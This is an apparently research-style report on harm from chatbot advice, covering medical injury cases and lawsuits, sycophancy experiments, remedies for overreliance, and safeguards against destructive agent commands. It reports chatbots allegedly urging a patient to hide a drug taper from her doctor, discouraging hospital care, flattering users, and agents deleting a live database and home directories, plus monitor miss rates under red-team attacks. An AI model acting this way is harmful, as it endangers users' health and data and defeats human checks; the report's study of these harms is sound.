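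The worst models gave advice with the potential for severe harm in 22.2% of cases. Omissions made up 76.6% of the errors, so a model was much more likely to leave out something the patient needed than to recommend something harmful. Omissions are also harder for users to catch, because someone who can look up a drug that a chatbot recommends may not know they need a blood test it didn't mention.

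The chance that a member of the public gets dangerous advice could be lower or higher than 22.2%. Doctors had found these cases hard enough to need a specialist, and most people ask simpler questions. But the doctors also described the cases properly, which the Oxford participants often failed to do. In the AI Security Institute's trial of everyday personal advice, reviewers judged only 0.09% of GPT-4o's messages potentially harmful. That rate is lower partly because the questions were easier and partly because it counts single messages, while the 22.2% counts whole cases and includes omissions.

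### A man who replaced salt with bromide

The clearest published case of someone being injured by following a chatbot's advice comes from doctors in Seattle. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had no history of mental illness. Within a day he was hallucinating and tried to leave, and the hospital held him under psychiatric care.

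When the man improved, he explained that he had read about the health effects of table salt (sodium chloride) and decided to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt for three months. Bromide builds up in the body and can cause psychosis. Doctors regularly saw bromide poisoning a century ago, when bromide was common in sedatives, but it is now rare. The man spent three weeks in hospital and recovered.

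Blood tests left little doubt that bromide had poisoned the man. The chatbot's role is less certain because the doctors never saw his conversation with it. When they asked an older version of ChatGPT what can replace chloride, its answer included bromide. It noted that the context matters but gave no specific health warning and didn't ask why they wanted to know. Bromide can replace chloride for some purposes, such as cleaning, so the man may have received an accurate answer about chemistry and applied it to food. The chatbot could have prevented the poisoning by asking what he was planning.

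### The pastor with blood clots

In July 2026 Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco. Winters had a pulmonary embolism, with blood clots in both lungs. He alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment before the embolism nearly killed him, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*. He says he had serious symptoms for six weeks, which the chatbot "had wrongly attributed to something else", in *Pastor Seeks Accountability After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care*, a press release from his lawyers, Tech Justice Law.

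His lawyers allege that GPT-4o advised him not to go to hospital, suggested that hospital care might be harmful, and appealed to his religious beliefs to strengthen his trust. They also say he withdrew from friends, family and doctors, and later lost his job and his home. The suit makes eight claims, including negligence and breaches of California's consumer protection and privacy laws, and accuses OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence.

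OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and that people should never use it as a substitute for medical care, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. His reply doesn't address what ChatGPT told Winters. The account from Winters's lawyers is also incomplete. They chose which parts of months of conversation to describe, and a patient who already wants to avoid hospital may ask leading questions. If the conversations do show ChatGPT repeatedly explaining away the symptoms of a clot, they would be strong evidence that it contributed to the delay.

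### The engineer who stopped taking her epilepsy medicine

Bowen Wan was a 31-year-old software engineer who had moved to Seattle from China. Her doctors had tried several epilepsy drugs before finding one that controlled her seizures, but the drug sometimes made it hard for her to find words. Amazon laid her off in November 2025, and she had only months to find another job if she wanted to stay in the United States. According to *Seattle Woman Died After Following ChatGPT's Medical Advice* (Cara, 2026), she feared the side effects would ruin her job interviews, so in January 2026 she asked ChatGPT about lowering her dose.

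Her parents sued OpenAI on 27 October 2026. Cara describes what they allege:

1. ChatGPT sometimes advised her to talk to her doctor, but eventually wrote a schedule for coming off the drug completely within weeks.
2. Wan had doubts, and the chatbot repeatedly encouraged her to continue.
3. On 29 January, before an appointment with her primary care doctor, it told her not to mention the plan.
4. She declined a blood test that would have revealed the falling level of the drug, and it praised her "very robust avoidance strategy".
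5. By 10 February she had stopped the drug and reported tiredness, trouble speaking and possible seizures. The chatbot reassured her that this was only withdrawal.

She died around 12 February, and a family friend found her two days later. The official cause was sudden unexpected death in epilepsy.

The parents also allege that no doctor had prescribed the schedule and that it went against the drug's approved instructions, according to *Don't Tell a Doctor* (Guetta, 2026, in Hebrew). Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that they accuse OpenAI of effectively practising medicine without a licence.

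Wan's family gave the *New York Times* access to all her transcripts, so outsiders have seen what the chatbot wrote, which the doctors in the bromide case had not. The transcripts contain more than 270,000 messages, and in 2025 she and ChatGPT exchanged an average of 1,500 a week. By the time of the tapering plan, ChatGPT had been advising her on relationships, insurance and medicines for almost three years, so she probably trusted the plan more than she would have trusted a search result.

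The advice to hide the plan from her doctor seems the most dangerous step. A doctor who heard about the bad tapering schedule would probably have stopped it, and the blood test might have had the same effect. If the allegations are accurate, the chatbot helped remove both chances to catch its mistake.

OpenAI called the death heartbreaking and said Wan had used an early version of ChatGPT that is no longer available. The company retired that model, GPT-4o, on 13 February 2026, about a day after she died. It had withdrawn an especially flattering update to GPT-4o in April 2025, so that update can't explain conversations nine months later. One of the main issues in the suit is whether GPT-4o still agreed too readily with users after the update was withdrawn.

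### Other suits over medical advice

A Texas couple sued OpenAI after their 19-year-old son, Sam Nelson, died of an overdose in 2025, CBS News reports. They allege that ChatGPT told him a combination of two substances was safe. OpenAI said in a statement, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*, that the conversations took place on an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it has continued to strengthen how ChatGPT responds in sensitive situations.

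In October 2026, David Rosenthal, a 39-year-old man from Washington state, also sued. According to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*, he alleges that ChatGPT helped him choose medicines and doses and reassured him when he went against his doctor. He was hospitalized with mental health problems soon after he began consulting it. The timing is consistent with harm from the advice, but people also tend to start asking about psychiatric medicines when their health is already getting worse.

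State governments have made similar claims. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general filed separate suits against OpenAI, and Florida had sued in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states mainly accuse the company of misleading the public about safety, and that dangerous medical advice is among their examples. A state could prove this charge without showing that the advice injured a particular person.

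### People in crisis

Most of the lawsuits over deaths concern people who were suicidal or had lost touch with reality. These cases fit this report's subject less neatly than the medical ones, because a person in crisis may not be looking for advice. But the families similarly argue that the chatbot agreed with a dangerous idea and the person acted on it.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious his conversations were but didn't end them (Fortune, 2025). An earlier suit, by Megan Garcia, blamed the chatbot company Character.AI and Google for the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026. Later, a Canadian mother sued OpenAI over her daughter's suicide (Law360, *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide*), and a man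 with bipolar disorder sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide (Law360, *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*).

The main case about violence concerns Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her and then himself in Connecticut in August 2025. Her estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT reinforced his delusions about her. Fortune (2025) calls it the first suit to link a chatbot to a homicide. The estate accuses Microsoft of approving the release of a more dangerous version of ChatGPT in 2024 despite knowing that OpenAI had cut safety testing short.

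Many of the private suits, including the Wan family's, are now in one coordinated proceeding in San Francisco. The proceeding covered 33 cases at the start of December 2026, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The court has not yet decided whether OpenAI can be held legally responsible, a question KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* covers.

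### Did the chatbot cause the act?

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death. In a November 2025 court filing, the company argued that Adam had thought about suicide for years before he used ChatGPT, that the chatbot had directed him to get help more than 100 times, and that he had broken its terms of use. The family's lawyers point to what the chatbot wrote at other times, including in his last conversations.

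Both sides could be right about the facts, since someone who had been at risk for years might still have survived if a particular conversation hadn't happened. California courts generally ask whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, so the families don't have to prove that the chatbot was the only cause. They do have to persuade a jury that it made a real difference, which is very hard to establish for one person because nobody can observe what Adam would have done without ChatGPT.

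The 100 referrals are also weaker evidence than they seem. They show that the system often detected the danger, but if it then continued the same conversation, the user may have learned to dismiss the referrals, much as people learn to click through permission prompts. But quotations that lawyers select from thousands of messages will make almost any long conversation look worse than it was.

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these shares are roughly 1.2 million and 560,000 people a week.

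These people weren't necessarily harmed by ChatGPT. In American government surveys, about one adult in 20 reports having seriously considered suicide in the past year, so any product with hundreds of millions of users will have many suicidal users. The figures would look much the same whether ChatGPT made some people worse, made some better, or had no effect. But with this many suicidal users, even rare failures matter. If the chatbot seriously mishandled one in 1,000 of them (an invented rate), that would be about 1,200 people every week.

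OpenAI also reported that an updated GPT-5 gave the response it wanted in 91% of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. The company chose conversations that were likely to go wrong, so the 9% failure rate can't be applied to the 1.2 million. The improvement is still considerable if the test resembles the conversations that matter.

### What a case can establish

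To show that a chatbot's advice injured someone, a case needs evidence of what the chatbot wrote, what the person did because of it, and whether that action caused the injury. The medical cases are strong in different places:

| Case | What the chatbot wrote | What the person did | Whether this caused the injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bromide poisoning | The patient's memory; doctors got a similar answer | The patient's account, supported by blood tests | Almost certain |
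| Winters | His lawyers' description | His own account | Plausible, since untreated clots can be fatal |
| Wan | Transcripts that reporters have read | Her messages to ChatGPT | Plausible, since stopping the drug can bring seizures back |
| Nelson | His parents' complaint | His parents' complaint | Depends on evidence about what he took |

One well-documented case is enough to prove that a kind of harm is possible. Developers can also learn from it what to fix, such as a chatbot that suggests a chemical substitute without asking how the user plans to use it. Doctors have long used case reports to spot side effects of new drugs.

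As with the public complaints about coding agents, these cases can't show how common the harm is, because nobody knows how many people received similar advice. Lawsuits are especially selective, because a family has to find the conversations, suspect the chatbot and find a lawyer. Someone who took the wrong medicine on a chatbot's advice and felt ill for a week is unlikely to sue.

So many people use chatbots that some deaths will also follow a consultation by coincidence. About six in every 1,000 people worldwide have epilepsy, so a billion chatbot users would include around six million people with the condition. Sudden unexpected death kills roughly one in 1,000 adults with epilepsy each year, which would mean about 6,000 deaths a year among those users even if no chatbot ever gave medical advice. Some of those people will have discussed their medicine with a chatbot shortly before they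 died. A count of people who consulted a chatbot and then died would therefore be almost meaningless as evidence of harm. The evidence in Wan's case is much stronger than timing alone, because the transcripts connect the advice to what she did.

### People whom the advice helped

The evidence of benefits has the same weaknesses. Bean and colleagues mention a 2023 newspaper story in which ChatGPT identified the cause of a child's chronic pain after 17 doctors had failed to. Like the bromide case, the story shows that such an outcome is possible, but not how often it happens. Patients whom a chatbot correctly sent to hospital have no reason to sue, so they leave fewer records than patients it harmed. According to a 2024 survey that Bean and colleagues cite, one in six American adults consulted chatbots about health at least once a month, so even small benefits could be large in total.

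In *First, Do NOHARM*, the best models scored 9.7 percentage points higher on safety than generalist doctors who answered the same kind of cases. This matters because the alternative to a chatbot is often a rushed appointment or no appointment. But the models worked alone from a doctor's description, and the models in the Oxford trial also did well under those conditions.

The best-known result for people in crisis comes from *Loneliness and Suicide Mitigation for Students Using GPT3-Enabled Chatbots* (Maples et al., 2024), a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion chatbot. Thirty of them, or 3%, credited Replika with stopping their suicidal thoughts. The survey had no comparison group and couldn't reach anyone who had died or had given up on the app. Still, these 30 people's statements that a chatbot helped them are about as good evidence as most of the complaints that one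 did harm.

In the Oxford trial, people who used GPT-4o tended to choose slightly more urgent care than the comparison group, but the difference was not statistically significant. Every group underestimated the urgency, so a push toward more urgent care would help many patients. It would also send some people to hospital unnecessarily, and Bean and colleagues want health services to watch for this as more people use chatbots.

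## What makes people more or less likely to follow bad advice?

General warnings that AI makes mistakes have made people less likely to follow bad advice in some experiments but had little effect in others. Paying people for correct answers has helped more consistently, though they still followed a lot of bad advice. Few of these experiments checked whether the warnings or payments also made people ignore good advice.

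### How a warning can leave people worse off

A warning that makes people distrust everything a chatbot writes will protect them from some wrong answers and cost them some right ones. Suppose people ask a chatbot 1,000 questions and it answers 900 correctly. Anyone who ignores its answer has an even chance of deciding well alone. All the numbers in this example are invented:

| | No warning | Warning |
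|---|---|---|
| Right answers that people follow | 810 of 900 | 720 of 900 |
| Wrong answers that people follow | 80 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Bad decisions after following a wrong answer | 80 | 50 |
| Bad decisions after ignoring a right answer | 45 | 90 |
| Bad decisions after ignoring a wrong answer | 10 | 25 |
| All bad decisions | 135 | 165 |

The warning cuts the rate at which people follow wrong advice from 80% to 50%, but bad decisions rise from 135 to 165 because people ignore 90 more right answers and only 30 more wrong ones. In an experiment that tested only wrong answers, the warning would look like a success.

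The same warning would help if more than a quarter of the chatbot's answers were wrong, or if following a wrong answer did more than twice as much damage as the other bad decisions. The second condition is plausible for shell commands, since a bad one can delete a home directory, while ignoring a good one may waste only a few minutes. For everyday questions, a warning that once helped could start to do harm as models improve.

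### Confident wording and admissions of doubt

A language model can state a wrong answer as smoothly as a right one, so its tone often gives readers no reason to check. If it expressed uncertainty when it was likely to be wrong, people would know which answers to check.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists several experiments on this question, including one in which Kim and colleagues varied how an AI search engine expressed doubt when people used it to answer medical questions. When it used the first person, as in "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with its answers less often and got more questions right. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that could be due to chance. With either wording, people still followed some wrong answers.

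The benefit of hedging depends on where the model hedges. If it hedges every answer, the hedge works like a general warning and may put people off right answers too. Another experiment used logic questions from a law school admission test and a numerical estimation task. It tested adding a disclaimer, highlighting uncertain passages, and leaving readers to work out the conclusion. These changes made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but generally didn't make them better at judging when to follow the model.

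### Explanations, sources and the cost of checking

An explanation can expose a mistake or make a wrong answer more convincing. It also makes the answer longer, so an experiment that only adds an explanation can't separate the effect of the reasons from the effect of the length.

Explanations that accompany AI advice have had mixed effects on overreliance. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) cites studies in which explanations reduced overreliance and others in which they increased it. It also cites a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together.

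Some of this disagreement may come from how much effort checking takes. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) summarises five experiments with 731 people, in which explanations reduced overreliance only if checking took less effort than doing the task alone. An explanation that points to one line in a manual saves the reader work, but three paragraphs about how two drugs interact may take longer to check than calling a pharmacist would.

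Cited sources should make answers easier to check. In another listed experiment, people relied more on an app's answers when it added explanations, whether the answers were right or wrong. They relied less on the wrong answers when the app cited sources. But a citation only helps if it is real and someone opens it, and the lawyers who filed invented court decisions had not checked theirs.

The content of an explanation matters too. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier research in which conversations with a chatbot reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. The effect disappeared when the researchers told the model to persuade people without using factual evidence. It is reassuring that evidence persuades people when the evidence is true, but a model can also invent evidence.

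### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy can remove the last doubts about a decision that someone already favours. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how common sycophancy is in 11 models. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Readers had judged all of these people to be in the wrong, but the models approved of their behaviour in 51% of cases on average.

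The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In each, they randomly gave people either replies that approved of their side in a conflict or replies that disapproved. In the first two, people imagined that they were in the conflict. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives in an eight-round chat. They then rated how far they were in the right and how willing they were to make amends, for example by apologising. The last two columns compare people who got approval with people who got disapproval:

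| Conflict | People | What else varied | Belief in being right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined | 804 | Warm or neutral tone | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined | 801 | Reply supposedly from a person or an AI | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real | 800 | Nothing | 25% higher | 10% lower |

For the real conflicts, willingness to make amends dropped by about half a point on a seven-point scale. Cheng and colleagues also analysed letters that participants wrote to the other person in the conflict. Among participants who got disapproving replies, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who got approval. A letter is closer to an action than a rating is, but the researchers didn't check whether people apologised in real life.

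Neither the warmth of a reply nor its supposed source made a detectable difference to people's judgments or intentions, although people trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it. Here too, people's trust in a reply was a poor guide to how much they relied on it.

The experiments had no neutral reply, so they can't separate the effect of approval, which may have made people less willing to apologise, from the effect of disapproval, which may have made them more willing. When the researchers tried neutral replies, people often took them as approval. It is also unclear who was in the right in the real conflicts, so some people who didn't want to apologise may have had nothing to apologise for.

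Users probably won't solve the problem by choosing a more critical chatbot, because they rated the approving replies about 9% to 15% higher in quality. Their stated likelihood of returning to the same adviser was also 13% higher after those replies.

Warning labels don't seem to be enough to stop people from following bad advice. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found that a label saying only that the adviser was an AI changed neither people's opinion of it nor its influence. Labels that described sycophancy and its effects did change people's opinion, but didn't reliably make them less likely to be influenced by the advice. One possible explanation in the paper is that the AI influences people by making them feel understood and cared for, and a label doesn't change that feeling.

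### General warnings

Many chatbots display a permanent notice that they can make mistakes. According to *The Transparency Trap* (2026), a disclaimer works only if people notice it, understand it and consider it relevant to their decision. People can overlook a line of small print under every chat because they stop paying attention to warnings they see repeatedly. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite research on security warnings in which varying a warning's appearance slowed this loss of attention.

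More specific labels can fail too. The same researchers describe a shopping experiment in which a chatbot promoted sponsored products. Fewer than one in four people noticed that it was steering them, and a "Sponsored" label didn't significantly reduce the effect.

Vicente and Matute tested warnings in three experiments where people played the part of doctors. Participants looked at pictures of tissue samples and decided whether each patient had an invented disease, depending on whether dark or light cells were in the majority. A simulated AI recommended an answer for each of 60 samples. It was always wrong about one type of sample, which appeared ten times, and right about the other 50. There were only two possible answers, so anyone who got one of those ten wrong had given the AI's answer:

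| Experiment | What people read about the AI | Wrong recommendations followed |
|---|---|---|
| First (175 students) | Nothing about its accuracy | 29% |
| | 80% of its recommendations are correct | 20% |
| | 20% of its recommendations are wrong | 13% |
| Second (198 adults) | No warning | About 30% |
| | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 17% |
| Third (243 adults, 78 of them without AI) | No warning | 35% |
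| | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 32% |

Vicente and Matute conclude that emphasising the risk of error works better than emphasising accuracy. The first experiment's averages of 13% and 20% fit that conclusion, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The only clear difference was between people who read that 20% of recommendations were wrong and people who read nothing about accuracy, and it was clear only in the second half of the AI's wrong recommendations.

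The general warning is also less reliable than the second experiment suggests. The same text lowered the rate at which people followed the advice by about 13 percentage points in the second experiment but by only 3 in the third, and the smaller drop could be due to chance.

The warning may have had a delayed benefit. After the 60 samples, the researchers switched off the AI and had people classify more samples alone. In the third experiment, people who had used the AI without a warning still made its characteristic mistake on 24% of the relevant samples, compared with 15% for those who had read the warning and 6% for those who had never had the AI. The difference between 24% and 15% wasn't statistically significant either.

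The warnings didn't noticeably hurt people's performance on samples where the AI was right, but the task could hardly have revealed such harm. Most of those samples were so easy that people almost never got them wrong, so someone who ignored a correct recommendation would still have given the right answer. A better test would use a task that people can't do well alone, because that is when they most need good advice.

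### What people know and how much time they have

People are easier to mislead about things they don't know. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, for example, a chatbot that had repeatedly been wrong still persuaded most students on a question they were unsure about.

People follow wrong advice even on tasks they know how to do. Everyone in Vicente and Matute's experiments had to pass a practice test first. In the third experiment, people without AI got only 4% of the critical samples wrong, while people with the faulty AI got about a third wrong. They could probably have classified most of those samples correctly on their own.

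Shaw and Nave found that people were more likely to follow the chatbot's puzzle answers if they trusted AI more, scored lower on a measure of reasoning ability, or enjoyed effortful thinking less.

In the same study, a limit of 30 seconds per question had surprisingly little effect on how often people followed wrong answers. People who worked alone did worse under the limit, and the chatbot's right answers made up for some of that loss. Thirty seconds may be enough to notice a trick in a short puzzle, though, and the result is weak evidence of how an engineer would act when trying to repair a failed server while customers wait.

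### Payment and feedback

Payment gives people a reason to check an answer, and feedback shows them whether they can trust the chatbot. When Shaw and Nave combined the two, people followed wrong answers more than a quarter less often. Scores also improved, and the improvement was larger when the chatbot gave right answers. This is some of the best evidence that a remedy can make people follow wrong advice less often without making them ignore right advice.

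The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. Marcoccia and colleagues tested money alone in three of their experiments on film details, with 10 cents at stake per question. In the version where people could choose whether to see the AI's answer and got a reminder of the payment before every question, the results were:

| | AI, no payment | AI, payment | No AI, payment |
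|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for the AI's answer (out of 6) | 5.27 | 4.53 | – |
| "I don't know" | 2% | 8% | 41% |
| Right | 11% | 16% | 27% |

Payment helped, but paid people with AI still did much worse than paid people without it. Paid people probably did better partly because they asked the AI less often, which would have led to fewer right answers if the AI had been good. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, so people couldn't avoid it. Payment still raised the share of right answers from 7% to 14%, which suggests that people also rejected more of the AI's answers after reading them. Nearly all of those answers were wrong, so the experiments can't show whether paid people would also have rejected right ones.

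Outside the laboratory, people often have far more than 10 cents at stake, so they may be more careful than these participants. But the lawyers who cited invented court decisions risked their reputations and still didn't check them. Feedback is also often slow or absent outside the laboratory.

### Weeks of use

People who use a chatbot for weeks may get out of practice at judging things for themselves. Rani and colleagues studied this with 67 people, who judged whether news items, each with a headline and a picture, were real or fabricated. Each person took part in three sessions over four weeks. A session had three stages:

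1. People judged four items alone.
2. They discussed the same items with GPT-4o, which tried to persuade them of the right answer, and then judged the items again.
3. They judged new items alone.

The chatbot raised people's accuracy on the items they discussed by about 21 percentage points. But their accuracy on new items was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. Nearly all of the decline was on fabricated news.

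The 15-point drop in accuracy compares the last stage of the final session with the last stage of the first session, when people had already used the chatbot. MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* wrongly describes it as a decline from before the study started. In the first stage of each session, before people used the chatbot that day, accuracy fell by only 6.8 points over the four weeks, which could be due to chance.

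If people had permanently lost the skill, their accuracy should have fallen about as much at the start of a session as at the end. The results fit better with tiredness or a temporary habit of relying on the chatbot. Boredom could also explain them, because the study had no group that did the same tests without the chatbot. Another 38 people joined but dropped out or failed attention checks.

The study also didn't test bad advice. Before it began, the researchers removed the items that the AI had misjudged, so its advice was nearly always right. People who get worse at spotting fabricated news may also get worse at spotting a chatbot's mistakes, but testing that would require a chatbot that sometimes makes mistakes.

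Many people may not notice a decline in their ability to detect. MIT News reports that about a quarter of participants felt they were improving, and that the researchers classed a fifth as having gradually begun to accept the AI's guidance passively.

Danry thinks a chatbot that asks questions would teach people more than one that gives answers. In the study, people whose chatbot asked guiding questions tended to judge items more accurately before using it, while people whose chatbot gave away the answer at the start tended to be less accurate. This is only a correlation, and people who reason well may have led the chatbot to ask more questions because they had more to discuss.

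### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing makes people think or answer for themselves before they can accept a suggestion. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested three versions:

- People saw the AI's suggestion only if they asked for it.
- People gave their own answer first, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer.
- People waited 30 seconds before the suggestion appeared.

Such designs reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. A company that uses these designs may therefore lose users to a competitor that doesn't.

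Participants in the Korean pension experiment also chose for themselves before seeing the advice, but no comparison group saw the advice first, so the experiment can't show whether the order made people more independent.

Cognitive forcing doesn't always work. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a study in which 373 people judged whether psychiatric patients were likely to become violent, and three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations.

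Their own experiment tested cognitive forcing in longer conversations. They asked 150 people to plan an imaginary trip to Paris and research a work presentation with a chatbot. At ten fixed points, the chatbot tried to steer the user with flattery, favouritism towards a brand, claims to human memories, topics the user hadn't raised, or harmful encouragement. A separate program, AI Watchdog, appeared as a cartoon dog beside the chat. In two groups, it barked and showed a warning when it detected one of these tactics. Each group had 30 people:

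| Group | Followed the chatbot's steering |
|---|---|
| No help | 71.7% |
| Briefing about the tactics beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing, plus writing an example of a manipulative message | 59.3% |
| Warning during the chat that people could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Warning during the chat that required a written reply | 63.0% |

Only the warning that people could dismiss clearly reduced how often they followed the chatbot's advice. The researchers had predicted that the warning with a required reply would work best, because people would have to stop and think. They suggest that writing the reply used up attention people needed to judge the chatbot's message, but they didn't measure attention. The difference between the two warnings may also be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that requiring a reply makes a warning less effective.

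The warnings changed people's choices without making them noticeably better at recognising manipulation. Participants could flag suspicious messages at any time, but 80% never flagged a manipulative one. Flattery was especially effective. People accepted 77% of the suggestions that came with it and flagged only 4% of those messages.

A lower following rate in this experiment doesn't always mean a better decision. It most clearly does in the choice between hotels, because the chatbot favoured the one with the lower rating and the higher price. Half of the people without help chose that hotel, compared with 13% of those who got the dismissable warning. But most of the other choices were about whether to accept a suggestion. Some suggestions were harmful, such as including clients' names in the presentation, but an ordinary suggestion after a compliment may be good.

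The researchers don't report how the warnings affected choices where the chatbot wasn't trying to steer anyone. This may matter because the dog gave people in the dismissable-warning group about 13 warnings each, and about four of these came at points where the researchers hadn't planned any manipulation. If people also rejected harmless suggestions after those warnings, some of the apparent benefit is the general distrust that the invented example illustrates.

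### Quiz answers and real actions

Almost all the evidence on remedies comes from tasks where a mistake had little or no consequence:

| Remedy | What people did | Stakes | Effect on following right advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| General warning | Classified invented tissue samples | None | None visible, but the task was easy |
| Payment | Answered questions about films | 10 cents a question | Not tested |
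| Payment and feedback | Solved trick questions | Payment for right answers | People still benefited from it |
| AI Watchdog's warnings | Made choices for an imaginary trip and presentation | None | Not reported |

None of these experiments had people run a command on their own computer, change a medicine or spend their own money, so they can't show how well the remedies work when people's own files or health are at risk.

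Interrupting people just before they take a risky action may help them make better decisions. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an experiment from conventional computer security in which dialogs temporarily blocked a risky action and drew attention to the important information. People who saw these dialogs were two to three times more likely to make an informed decision. Researchers could test a similar pause when someone pastes a chatbot's command into a terminal, and count how many harmful and harmless commands people then run.

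## Which safeguards work even when the user misses the error?

The most dependable safeguards either limit what a command can reach or keep the original files until the user confirms a change. Both can prevent damage that nobody anticipated. They protect files much better than they protect secrets or people's health, and some block so much ordinary work that users turn them off.

Safeguards can act before the model answers, before someone carries out the answer, or afterwards. To compare them, suppose Maria asks an agent to delete a folder of temporary files from her project. The agent writes `rm -rf temp/ ~/`, which would delete both that folder (`temp/`) and her home directory (`~/`). Her home directory contains her photographs and the project itself. Maria approves the command without reading it. A similar command wiped a Mac user's home directory in December 2025.

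### Rules for the model

Ideally, the model would never write that command. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave. The October 2025 version gives deleting every file in response to "clean up my desktop" as an example of misunderstanding a task (OpenAI, 2025). Models should prefer actions that are easy to reverse. Before an irreversible one, they can back up the files or do a dry run, which rehearses an action without changing anything. If they don't know what the user wants, they should err on the side of caution.

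In one example, a user wants to clear out their email, and the model offers to archive old promotions instead of deleting them. This protects even a user who agrees without thinking, because the messages still exist. In August 2026, OpenAI added a section to the document about being clear on a model's capabilities and limits, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*.

The rules also cover medical symptoms. In a Model Spec example summarised by the blogger phosseini, a user feels dizzy. The model should mention possible causes, such as dehydration, without attempting a diagnosis, and encourage the user to see a professional. Askell and Carlsmith, the main writers of Anthropic's equivalent document, Claude's constitution, want Claude to avoid "inappropriate, dangerous, or harmful" actions. ChatAI's *Anthropic Updates Claude's Constitution With New Detail on Safety, Ethics, and Helpfulness*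 says that Claude should direct people to emergency services or give basic safety guidance when a life is at risk. Recognising the emergency is the hard part, as the inconsistent advice in the Oxford trial showed.

These documents state what the companies want, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec. In *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), OpenAI expected agents to control their side effects carefully, but four months later GPT-5.6 was deleting users' home directories.

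*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) measured how often OpenAI's models followed the rules in the company's Model Spec in 596 short conversations, with another OpenAI model as the grader. GPT-4o complied in 72% of them, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. Some of the improvement may come from changes to the rules after OpenAI had trained the older models. The score gives every prompt equal weight, so breaking an instruction to write only one haiku counts as much as mishandling an emergency. The test leaves out agents, so it doesn't measure how likely a model is to delete Maria's files.

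### Previews and limits on reach

If the model does write the command, putting `echo` in front of it prints a preview with /home/maria/ in place of the tilde. The preview could reveal the mistake, but it doesn't help Maria because she doesn't read it.

A sandbox doesn't depend on the user's attention. If it lets the agent change files only in the project folder, the operating system will block the agent from deleting the user's photographs stored elsewhere. The agent can still delete everything in the project, because it needs permission to change those files to do its job.

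Tighter limits block more legitimate work. Zhong and colleagues found 41 reports in which a sandbox didn't suit the task, for example because it blocked tests or program builds. Some products then ask whether to run the command again outside the sandbox. The user then has to answer prompts again, and repeated requests encourage people to turn the sandbox off.

Wang and colleagues found that 16 of 21 agent products let users limit what an agent can reach, but someone has to set the limit correctly. In July 2025, an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a live database. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a sandbox that was too permissive and let the agent change the live database during development work. Models can help write the rules that set these limits, but in one system that Wang and colleagues describe, a model produced only 71% of the rules needed.

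### Automated checks on an agent's commands

A second model can review each command before it runs. Anthropic's auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers, so it would probably block Maria's.

The safety company Apollo Research tested auto mode by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic reports that auto mode missed 12% of the attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. Anthropic never saw some of the attacks, so it couldn't have adjusted auto mode to fit them. Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, so 7% isn't the miss rate in everyday use.

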